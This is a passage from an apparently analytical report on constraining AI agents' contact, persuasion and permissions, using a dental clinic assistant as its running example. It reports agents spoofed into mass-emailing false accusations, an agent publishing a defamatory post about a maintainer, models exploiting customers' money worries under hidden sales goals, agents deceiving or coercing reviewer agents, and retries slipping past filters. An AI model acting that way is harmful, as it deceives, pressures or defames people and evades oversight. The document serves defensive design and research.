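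Names can also mislead an agent about who is contacting it. The same researcher later changed a display name to match that of Ash's owner and opened a new private channel. Ash had caught this trick in an existing channel by checking the account's permanent number, but in the new one it accepted the name. Posing as the owner, the researcher invented an emergency involving a dangerous person and told Ash to warn as many contacts as possible. Ash emailed its entire mailing list and other people too. If Ash had held a grant for five recipients a day, the false accusation would have reached five people, even though Ash believed it.

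Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules in a document that the researcher could still edit, and then used the document to get Ash to send unauthorised emails. Ash at first refused about half the time, but gave in each time after the researcher changed the wording. A contact grant should therefore be stored where neither the agent nor the people it talks to can rewrite it. These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. The researchers had given the agents few restrictions and had not followed OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people message an agent.

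Requiring an agent to declare that it is automated creates a different problem, because an agent rewarded only for getting through would have a reason to hide it. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces an agent's complaint that websites block bots whether or not they identify themselves. The clinic avoids this problem because its harness adds the label to every text, whatever the model writes.

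### Publishing about someone

A public post has no particular recipient, so the contact grant does not fit it. The person most affected may be the post's subject, who never gave the agent a reference and so cannot revoke one. In a mild case from *Agents of Chaos*, the owner of an agent named Ash asked for a summary of recent events and a post about it, and Ash published an account that named six researchers without their consent. One of them objected, and Ash offered to remove the name, but the post was already public.

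A harsher case began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who understands the code to take part in any new contribution. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) recounts that the agent researched Shambaugh's work and personal information, then published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts. Shambaugh could close the code request, but he had no control over the agent's blog.

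The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In messages quoted in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, the operator describes giving the agent its own accounts and telling it to blog frequently about its work. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, but nobody can verify this. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 percent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 percent, and that a human wrote it while posing as an agent at 5 percent.

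If the operator's account is true, the agent could publish on any subject without approval. Instructing it to blog only descriptions of code would have been sensible, but software can't reliably check what a post is about. Software could search drafts for the names and usernames of people the agent has dealt with, and hold back any draft that contains one. That would catch a post with Shambaugh's name in the title but miss one about "the reviewer who closed my request".

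Holding every post for approval is safer, as long as someone reads the drafts. At the clinic, even a polite public reply to a bad review could confirm that the reviewer is a patient, so the manager would have to check each draft for that. This is reasonable for a few posts a month. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted much less involvement. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

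## Limiting how an agent may influence a choice

The harness can block a tool call that texts a patient, but it can't block persuasion this way, because persuasion isn't a separate tool call. The clinic's assistant can persuade patients in the same sentences that answer their questions.

The largest experiment on persuasive chatbots suggests that explaining and persuading are hard to separate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, each instructed to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared eight prompts. The most effective one, which instructed the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that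 only instructed it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A ban on supplying facts would therefore weaken persuasion but also make the assistant useless.

A designer has to limit persuasion indirectly, for example by restricting the data the model receives, the goal it works towards or the messages it can choose from.

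### Personal data

Withholding personal data is easy to enforce, because the harness controls which memories enter the prompt. It is less clear how much this weakens persuasion.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent's side were 81.2 percent higher than when they debated a person without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 21.9 percent higher than with a person who also lacked it, a difference that could be due to chance.

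Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect from personalisation. They tried adding each participant's starting opinion and reasons to the prompt, training models on personalised conversations, and using a second model with personal data to pick the most persuasive reply. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any study. The average effect of a conversation was 9.4 points.

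The two results now conflict less. The debate paper originally reported that GPT-4 with personal data significantly outperformed GPT-4 without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7 percent advantage in the odds (95 percent confidence interval −2.9 to +127.6 percent). With only 150 people in each GPT-4 group, the experiment could not distinguish a large benefit from none. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the benefit far more precisely, but only for political opinions in one country.

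Reply length may also matter. GPT-4 had to keep each debate contribution to one or two sentences, while the models in the larger study could fill their replies with facts. Personal data might help more when a reply has room for only one argument, but neither study tested this.

Later research is still mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict partly because researchers personalise in different ways. A message can only signal that it is meant for the reader, or it can address the reader's reasons for hesitating.

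Withholding a patient's age or occupation from the assistant protects privacy but probably won't make the assistant much less persuasive on average. The case for withholding data is stronger when the data reveal a weakness that the assistant could exploit, though patients often reveal such weaknesses in conversation.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model always recommended the refund without the instruction, but with it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as a reason.

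Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money worries in this way, with no stored data and only one sentence from the customer to go on. For the nine open-source models, the hidden goal raised the share of replies that exploited the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points more when the customer was short of money than when the customer said money was not an issue. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. The study measured what the models wrote, not what customers would have done.

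The clinic could have a separate program reduce each message to a question from a fixed list, so that the assistant never learns that money is tight. But an honest adviser needs that information to suggest a cheaper option.

### Length and speed

The harness can limit the length of an agent's replies and delay them, and there is good evidence that doing both reduces persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters on ten British policy questions. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second.

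The researchers then limited some of the AI conversations to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The AI's effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points, from about 14 to about 10, which made it no more persuasive than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool built around the AI. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, which probably explains much of the drop in persuasiveness. It also explains why participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100.

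The researchers set the word limit in the prompt, but the models followed it only loosely, so the researchers had to adjust the target every day. A harness can be stricter by rejecting any reply over 60 words and requesting a shorter one. Cutting the reply off at 60 words would be riskier, because the last sentence might contain a warning about side effects.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. That fading comes too late for a patient who paid £250 for whitening on the day. The clinic could enforce a waiting period before payment, although a follow-up after months can't show how much persuasion fades in a few days.

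### The assigned goal

The assigned goal seems to matter most of the three inputs. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five AI models under different instructions.

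| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

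About 20 percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Switching from search to chat did not significantly change how often people chose one, but the rate more than doubled when the model was told to persuade. The warning and labels reduced the rate by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for removing the instruction to persuade.

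Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the model had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others, which suggests they were no less satisfied. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the rest. A clinic, by contrast, would promote whichever treatment earns it the most, which may not suit the patient.

Keeping the goal but banning the worst tactics appears to achieve less. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them. Others talked to a model told to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In conversations about public policy, such tactics appeared in 8.8 percent of the first model's replies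 and 30.3 percent of the second's. Yet the two models often had similar effects on what participants believed and did.

The harness can keep out a sales goal to the extent that it controls the prompt, but such a goal can also enter through the surrounding software. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. This made two open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive without any change to the models that wrote the replies. If the clinic tests different wordings and keeps those that sell the most whitening, it has given the assistant a sales goal without writing one in the prompt. A rule against sales goals therefore has to cover any program that ranks replies and any training that uses sales results.

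### A fixed set of messages

The clinic can go further and let the assistant choose only from approved texts. Suppose there are eight texts and four possible sending times. The assistant then has 32 options, and choosing one takes five yes-or-no decisions, or 5 bits:

$$\log_2(8 \times 4) = 5$$

A free reply offers far more choice. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a reply has 200 tokens and the model can choose each from a vocabulary of 100,000, the upper limit is

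$$200 \times \log_2(100{,}000) \approx 3{,}300 \text{ bits}$$

Most of those sequences would be gibberish, so the real range is much smaller, but it is still enormous compared with 32 options.

The number of bits in a choice limits how much the assistant can tailor its messages. However much it knows about its patients, one five-bit choice can sort them into at most 32 groups. Treating each of 4,000 patients differently would take about 12 bits. Three messages allow 15 bits, so the number of messages must also be limited. A blank that the harness fills with a price from the price list gives the assistant no extra choice, but a blank where the assistant can write ten tokens of its own adds as many as 166 bits, more than enough for a tailored phrase such as "before your wedding".

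The limit does not restrict how persuasive each text is. If the clinic approves only one text and sends it to everyone at the same time, the assistant has zero bits of choice, but the text could still frighten hundreds of patients into buying a treatment.

Fixed texts can be quite persuasive. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with 200-word messages written by the same models. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the messages for GPT-4o and 52 percent more for GPT-4.5. These results imply that the messages still moved opinions by about 7 points. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, a third of the participants read fixed cards instead of talking to a model. When participants chose between invented health supplements, the cards strengthened existing preferences more often than a model that had a goal but no instructions to manipulate. The cards claimed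 to quote reviews from focus groups, which may have made them unusually convincing.

The main advantage of fixed texts is that a person can read them all. A dentist can review eight texts in an afternoon and test how patients respond to each, but could not check thousands of different replies. Whoever approves the texts is then responsible for them, and that person's pay should not rise with sales.

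No fixed list of approved texts covers every question, so a mixed design works better for the clinic. The assistant can answer questions about opening hours and preparation for visits in its own words, but uses approved texts for anything the clinic sells. The harness can reliably control the buttons and pages for paid treatments, but it needs a model to recognise that a free-text question about "a brighter smile" concerns one of them.

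Comparisons need a stricter format because omissions can persuade too. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that the tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. When told to persuade, models wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others. The harness can prevent this by showing all options in random order, with pre-written descriptions of equal length. The clinic's page on stained teeth would then give equal space to whitening, an ordinary cleaning and doing nothing.

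### A second model as a filter

If the assistant writes freely, the harness can have a second model check each reply before the patient sees it, although such checks are sometimes wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether 13 such detectors could distinguish replies that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. All the replies promoted an option, and guessing would have been right half the time. General-purpose models with no special training reached at most 62 percent accuracy. The best detector trained on labelled examples reached 79 percent from the reply alone and 83 percent when it could also read the customer's message.

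The detector made more errors with the customers who most needed protection. For replies by the open-source models, it missed 15 to 29 percent of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8 to 16 percent for customers who had said the opposite. One possible reason is that comforting and manipulative sentences both mention the person's distress, so they use many of the same words. People also find the distinction difficult. Two human annotators agreed closely on whether a reply promoted an option, but less closely on whether it exploited the customer.

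A filter can stop more harmless replies than bad ones when most replies are harmless. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes 1,000 replies, of which 50 put improper pressure on a patient. A filter that catches 80 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest would stop 40 bad replies and 95 harmless ones. Staff reviewing all 135 would find about seven in ten harmless, and might start approving replies without reading them.

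Filters also weaken when customers' wording or circumstances are unfamiliar. Jiang and colleagues found that paraphrasing replies to remove telltale phrases made little difference. Detection suffered more when customers described their situation in unfamiliar words, and more still when the training examples didn't include their type of vulnerability. Operators can also hide a sales goal by telling the model to write like a neutral adviser. The detectors still recognised exploitation in such replies, but could barely detect whether an operator had set a goal. Training on several styles of hidden goal recovered much of the lost accuracy.

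An assistant that can keep rewriting a blocked reply is more likely to get a bad one past the filter. If the filter misses 20 percent of bad replies and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five bad versions gets through is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 percent. After the filter blocks one reply, the harness should send an approved text or pass the patient to staff.

Even an accurate filter might not stop the most influential messages. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. Some of them used a model with a hidden harmful goal. The researchers scored the conversations with four published methods for detecting manipulation and related faults. Eight of the nine scores had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had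 a correlation of only 0.14. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. A clinic may still want to block such appeals, because it is wrong to frighten a patient even if the patient's beliefs don't change.

A filter can probably answer narrow questions more reliably than it can apply a general test for manipulation. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a classifier that sorted sales replies into accurate, misleading and false matched the researchers' labels in all 30 test cases. Another classifier, which sorted remarks in committee discussions into favourable and unfavourable, agreed with human labels only 76.9 percent of the time, so the researchers dropped it.

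Checking facts also protects patients from inaccurate claims they are unlikely to notice. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both were about equally persuasive. A fact-checking filter would therefore make the clinic's assistant more truthful but not necessarily less persuasive.

### Abilities inside the model

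Filters leave the assistant's ability to persuade intact. In principle, developers could remove that ability with further training, a method called unlearning. They could also lock it, so that the model could use it only when an authorised person supplied a key. Either would protect patients even if the clinic's other limits failed, but the harness could not verify that the ability had been removed or locked. The harness can only select which model to run, keep that version fixed and test it.

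Differences between the models that Jiang and colleagues tested suggest that some restraint is possible. GPT-4.1-mini promoted the operator's hidden choice in 66.9 percent of replies and GPT-5.4-mini in 31.3 percent. The newer GPT-6.1-sol did so in 2.1 percent or less, whatever the form of the instruction. But newer models are not always more restrained. The newest Gemini model in the study exploited money worries more than most others, with a difference of 21.6 percentage points.

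These results show that a model can decline a sales goal, but it may still be able to pursue one. The hidden goal always contradicted the model's own recommendation, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.1-sol would also refuse to promote a treatment that suited the patient. Because much of a model's persuasiveness comes from the facts it presents, training that removed its ability to pursue a sales goal might also make it worse at explaining things.

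People who can retrain a model can probably undo such a change. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 to 9 points without retraining it, by using a second model to select its replies. The small model then matched or outperformed a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. An agent with a restrained model could likewise use an unrestrained one to write its messages. The harness can prevent that by blocking the agent's access to other models.

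### Separating advice from sales

A human adviser who earns a commission has a reason to recommend the product that pays most. Professions often deal with this by separating advice from sales, and the clinic can do the same with two agents:

```
adviser  receives:  the patient's question, treatment facts, prices
         never:     profits, sales targets, past sales
         may:       answer in its own words

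seller   receives:  the treatment the patient selected with a button
         may:       show fixed terms and a price, take the booking
         never:     write free text, or send anything to the adviser
```

This design aims for a property that security researchers call noninterference. If no information about profit reaches the adviser, doubling the profit on whitening cannot change its answers. The harness can enforce this without judging whether any answer is fair, because it controls each agent's prompt, data and channels. But the two agents must not share a conversation history or memory, because the seller's goal could reach the adviser that way.

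Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, but they did not test a system with two agents. The nearest evidence is their chat with neutral descriptions, where the models had no instruction to persuade and described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same style.

The separation does not guarantee neutral advice. The adviser may guess from general knowledge that clinics make money on whitening, and it may have leanings from its training. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) cites work by Potter and colleagues in which biased models shifted users' opinions although no one had designed them to persuade. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, 13.9 percent of the open-source models' replies promoted the option that later became the operator's goal, even though the models had not yet received any goal.

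The clinic can also bias the adviser through the facts it supplies. If the treatment sheet leaves out cheaper whitening strips from a pharmacy, the adviser may not mention them. And if the manager rewrites the adviser's prompt whenever sales fall, those edits reintroduce the sales goal. A dentist with no share in the sales should therefore approve the treatment facts and any change to the prompt. This review adds expense, and a small clinic where the dentist is also the owner may have no such dentist.

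### Useful persuasion

One objection to all these limits is that some persuasion is good for people. Dentists try to persuade patients to attend check-ups, and *Never say never* studies chatbots that encourage patients to attend physiotherapy. *Contextualized Counterspeech* cites work by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction lasted. An assistant that could send only eight texts could not answer a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory.

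Strict limits on an agent's influence might reduce donations to charity. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

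The abilities that make this possible can serve bad causes too. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. So the limits need to depend on the goal as well as the technique, and software can apply such limits only if someone has recorded the goal and who chose it.

Some limits interfere with useful persuasion more than others. Removing the sales goal does not weaken a reminder about check-ups. Fixed texts may also be enough for simple health messages, given how well the cards worked in the supplement experiment. Strict length limits do more harm when someone needs a detailed answer, because they reduce how much people learn as well as how much the assistant persuades them.

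The clinic could therefore let patients grant the assistant a persuasive goal. A patient who wants to stop smoking before gum surgery might press a button to request 30 days of encouragement. The harness would then add that goal to the prompt, allow longer replies, and remove the goal when the 30 days end or the patient presses "stop". For goals the patient has not chosen, such as attending a check-up, the assistant would use texts approved by the dentist. Neither arrangement would let it promote whitening. A patient who asks for help to stop smoking has not agreed to false statistics or threats, so the harness would still need a filter to catch them, and that filter would be imperfect.

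## Combining, delegating and enlarging grants

The limits described so far treat memory, outreach and persuasion separately, but the dental clinic's assistant uses them together. Suppose it may read comfort notes to prepare for visits, write freely to answer patients, and mention paid treatments. When a patient writes about tomorrow's visit, the assistant could read that the patient fears needles and reply: "I know injections worry you. With sedation for £180 you would barely notice them, and we have one slot left this week." The clinic had a good reason for each grant, but the combination lets the assistant use a patient's fear to sell a treatment.

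*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a general problem of workflows. Permission to cross one boundary does not imply permission to cross the next, so an agent can be allowed to access a document without being allowed to send it.

### A rule for the whole run

Withdrawing the permission to mention treatments after the assistant reads a comfort note is not enough, because the harness can't reliably recognise an offer in free text. The clinic needs a stricter rule for each run, meaning one job from start to finish. A run that has read a health note may send only approved texts:

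```
read_note(patient):
    run.health = true
    return the note

send(message):
    if run.health and message is not on the care list:
        refuse
    deliver the message
```

The care list contains texts that a dentist has approved and that offer nothing for sale. The ban on offers is necessary because the clinic also has an approved text about sedation. Without the ban, a run could exploit patients' fear by sending that text only to those with a needle note, even if it wrote none of the text itself.

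| Step | Run A: prepare tomorrow's visits | Run B: answer a question about prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the note "needles"; the harness turns the flag on | Reads the price list; the flag stays off |
| 2 | Writes its own message offering sedation; the harness refuses it | Explains the price of a check-up in its own words; the harness delivers it |
| 3 | Chooses "We have set aside extra time for your visit"; the harness delivers it | Asks for the patient's comfort note; the purpose label blocks it, so the flag stays off |

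Run A could still evade the rule by leaving a task for a later run, such as "ring these 40 patients about sedation". The task doesn't mention anyone's health, but the assistant chose the names from health notes. The flag therefore has to carry over to everything the run writes, including memories, tasks and requests to the receptionist, who could pass on the offer. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the principle that labels should survive when an agent summarises data, delegates work or moves data between tools, and that removing a label should itself require authority.

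Reviewers can't write a separate rule for every combination of grants, since even ten grants form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. In Parkinson and colleagues' design for elastic least privilege, the organisation labels each grant with a few properties and forbids certain combinations of them. One such rule, the Agents Rule of Two, forbids a session from having all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that sends information out or changes something.

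Applied strictly, that ban would stop the clinic's assistant from rebooking anyone, because a patient's text is untrusted, the patient's record is sensitive, and the reply leaves the clinic. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that such bans block legitimate work. They suggest that the owner approve individual exceptions, or that a trusted step clean the data before a separate session uses it. The care list is less work for the clinic, because it narrows the outgoing channel without closing it.

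### Least autonomy

A rule for one run does not cover several agents that each hold part of a dangerous combination. Parisel designed the theory of least autonomy for this case, and it addresses two problems that a review of individual permissions can miss. The first is gatekeeping, where an agent has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for someone else. The second is composition, where an agent's effective autonomy includes the actions of other agents it can influence.

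Parisel arranges an organisation's resources in a tree, much like an organisation chart, and measures how far apart two actions are:

$$d(a,b) = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

$D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole organisation as 0. $F$ ranges from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two resources. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

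Suppose the clinic's tree divides into care, which holds the health notes, and the front office, which holds bookings, phone numbers and treatment offers. Only the clinic as a whole contains both notes and offers, so $D$ is 0. If $F$ is 1.75, the value Parisel's example gives to audit evidence, the distance between notes and offers is 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875. Bookings and phone numbers are both in the front office, so if $F$ is 1, the distance between them is 0.125.

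A system has to meet three conditions to satisfy least autonomy:

- No agent's effective autonomy may span more than a set distance.
- Someone must have explicitly authorised every influence link above a chosen threshold.
- No two agents may form a dangerous pattern, for instance where an agent that can approve access to a resource can also influence the agent that receives the access.

Parisel's example sets the maximum distance at 0.5, so a single assistant with access to both notes and offers would exceed it. Splitting the assistant into a records agent and a sales agent would not help if the two could exchange messages, because each one's reach would include the other's actions. Parisel treats every such channel as two-way, since even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results that can influence whoever assigned the tasks.

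The theory assumes that the tree reflects the separations that matter, that the list of channels is complete, and that agents might cooperate. The security staff choose the sensitivity labels, the threshold and the maximum distance. The measure does not account for how serious an operation is or what a message contains, so an assistant that reads a note and sends a text from the care list gets the same score as one that writes a sales pitch. If the clinic followed the theory strictly, it would separate these jobs permanently, whereas the run rule lets one assistant do both at different times. The clinic could still use the distances to find which pairs of grants need a run rule.

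### Handing a grant to a sub-agent

*PCM* (2026), a protocol for verifiable messages between agents, uses a signing service to ensure that agents pass on only weaker grants. An agent that holds a grant may ask the service for a child grant based on it. The service issues the child grant only if the original allows delegation and is still valid, and the child grant is narrower and expires no later. Nobody has to approve the child grant, because it adds no authority.

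The original grant in each chain must come from a person, who approves its exact terms. This grant lasts at most 24 hours. The approver cannot be the run's owner or the grant's recipient, so a dentist working alone would need a second person to use the scheme.

Numerical limits need an extra safeguard. Suppose a booking has two reminders left, and the assistant delegates the booking to three sub-agents, each with a limit of two. No sub-agent has a higher limit than the assistant, but the patient could receive six texts. So the harness should keep one counter for the booking and make every copy of the grant use it. Parkinson and colleagues apply the same idea to budgets, which sub-agents share with the agent that created them.

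Their sub-agents also inherit the session's properties. At the clinic, if a run has read a health note, any sub-agent it creates would be restricted to the care list from the start. If a sub-agent reads the note and reports only that "this patient would value a calmer visit", the main assistant also needs the restriction, because it has learned something from the note.

### When one agent persuades another

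Weak grants give little protection if an agent can persuade a more powerful one to act for it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five settings. In three of them, one agent asked a reviewing agent to approve a data-protection proposal, a piece of code with a security flaw, or a report that had to follow a research plan. Every request contained grounds for rejection, and the reviewer could consult the relevant documents. The researchers told the requesting agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer, and compared the results with runs without that instruction. For coercion, they gave the requesting agent tools that could penalize the reviewer or put a named person at risk.

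In a fourth setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. When the agent was not instructed to exert undue influence, it got its preferred slot in 2.7 percent of runs.

| Instruction | Rise in approvals, three review settings | Got its preferred slot | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 53.5% | 44.7% |

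In the fifth setting, two agents did research together, and one secretly aimed to redirect the other. Persuasion made the other agent change direction 21.4 percentage points more often. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade another copy of itself, the increase was more than 62 points.

The categories overlap in practice. Although the instruction to persuade forbade false claims, 57 percent of the persuasion transcripts from the review settings contained at least one, compared with 3.5 percent without the instruction. Reviewers handled threats much better than lies, so an agent that resists open pressure may still be easy to deceive. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80 percent of the time, and they never gave a threat as their reason for approving a request.

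These results measure what agents can do when told to, not how often they do it unprompted. Repetition may explain part of the rise in approvals, because the influencing agent could try again after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. The effects varied widely between pairs of models.

In the code reviews, many approvals rested partly on the requesting agent's claims about how the company would run the software, such as which traffic would reach it. The agent had no way of knowing this, yet the reviewer repeated the claims as fact. This suggests that approvals should rely on information from the harness instead. At the clinic, for example, an agent that holds the patient records should release a note only when the request includes a reference that the harness issued for that patient and purpose. A message saying that the dentist needs the note urgently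 would then make no difference. When a decision needs judgement, the harness should supply the facts.

### Asking for more authority

Some jobs need more authority than the assistant normally holds. Under elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues propose, an agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. If the budget runs out, the software withdraws everything the agent has borrowed. The cost per minute is

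$$s \sum_g h_g w_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the power of each borrowed grant, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access. The factor $h_g$ rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier $s$ rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three Rule of Two properties and 3 when it has two. The software always refuses a grant that would add the third.

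Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated attack on a coding agent. A hostile instruction makes the agent request access to one private code repository per minute and then try to publish the contents. The software blocks publication because the session already combines untrusted input with private data. After eight repositories, the agent is using 49 units of its budget per minute while only 5 are refilled, and the budget can't cover a ninth. The owner then receives one question covering 22 repositories instead of 22 separate questions. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight.

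When the agent plans, it also sees how much of its budget each permission would use, so it can choose a route that uses less. For example, if the assistant can tell a patient about a delay with a text from the care list, it doesn't need to borrow permission to write freely. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested whether seeing these amounts changes what models choose, but the budget applies either way.

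Time limits suit read access better than permission to message people. One example of a time limit allows write access for 20 minutes. If the clinic lent its texting tool for that long, the assistant could send 1,200 texts at one per second, and ending the loan would not recall any of them. Parkinson and colleagues note that their budget limits exposure, not harm, and recommend that irreversible actions either require approval each time or stay forbidden. The clinic should therefore limit how many messages the assistant can send and specify which patients can receive them.

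### Choosing a recipient as approval

The clinic can often avoid a separate approval question. *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) recommends inferring authorisation from what people designate, as when choosing a file also lets a program open it. The same approach works for message recipients. If a dentist is ill on Thursday, the receptionist can open Thursday's list, select the twelve affected patients and press "tell them the visit is moving". That creates twelve contact grants, each for one message from the approved template.

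This works only if the receptionist makes the choice. If the model ticks the names in advance, the receptionist is again approving a suggestion, and with a "select all" button, one careless click could authorise messages to all 4,000 patients. Choosing a recipient permits contact but doesn't settle what the message may say, so the button also has to fix the purpose and the text. When a patient asks the assistant to message a relative, the patient has chosen the recipient, but the relative has not agreed to be contacted.

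### How carefully people read permission prompts

When the assistant has to ask for permission, the user's approval may not show that they considered the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding tool approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

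According to the software vendor Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while an automated classifier blocked 89 percent. The testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Yet users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they pay more attention when asked occasionally about the whole job.

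Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners. Only 47.7 percent believed they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents paid more attention to unusual or risky requests, and 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

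Fatigue does not explain everything, however. In Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as publicly announcing that the user was travelling, went beyond the assigned task. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

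People who decided on all 18 actions approved 40 percent of the excessive ones. Those who first set their own rules saw only about 11 prompts on average, but approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. Still, fewer prompts did not produce stricter decisions. People were especially likely to approve contact that seemed helpful. Depending on the group, 84 to 100 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21 to 48 percent approved the public post.

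### What the approver should see

Many permission prompts don't give people enough information to decide well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without its effects. A request to run `setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

Explanations written by the agent create a different problem, because an agent seeking more authority has a reason to present its request favourably, and a hostile email may have influenced what it writes. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, agents won many approvals with claims the reviewer could not check. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend building the explanation from trusted facts held by the software that issues grants, such as the task, the access requested and the data already seen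 in the session.

Suppose the clinic's assistant has read a needle note and wants to write to the patient freely. It might tell the manager that "a quick personal message would really help this anxious patient". The harness should show this instead:

```
Request:      one message outside the care list
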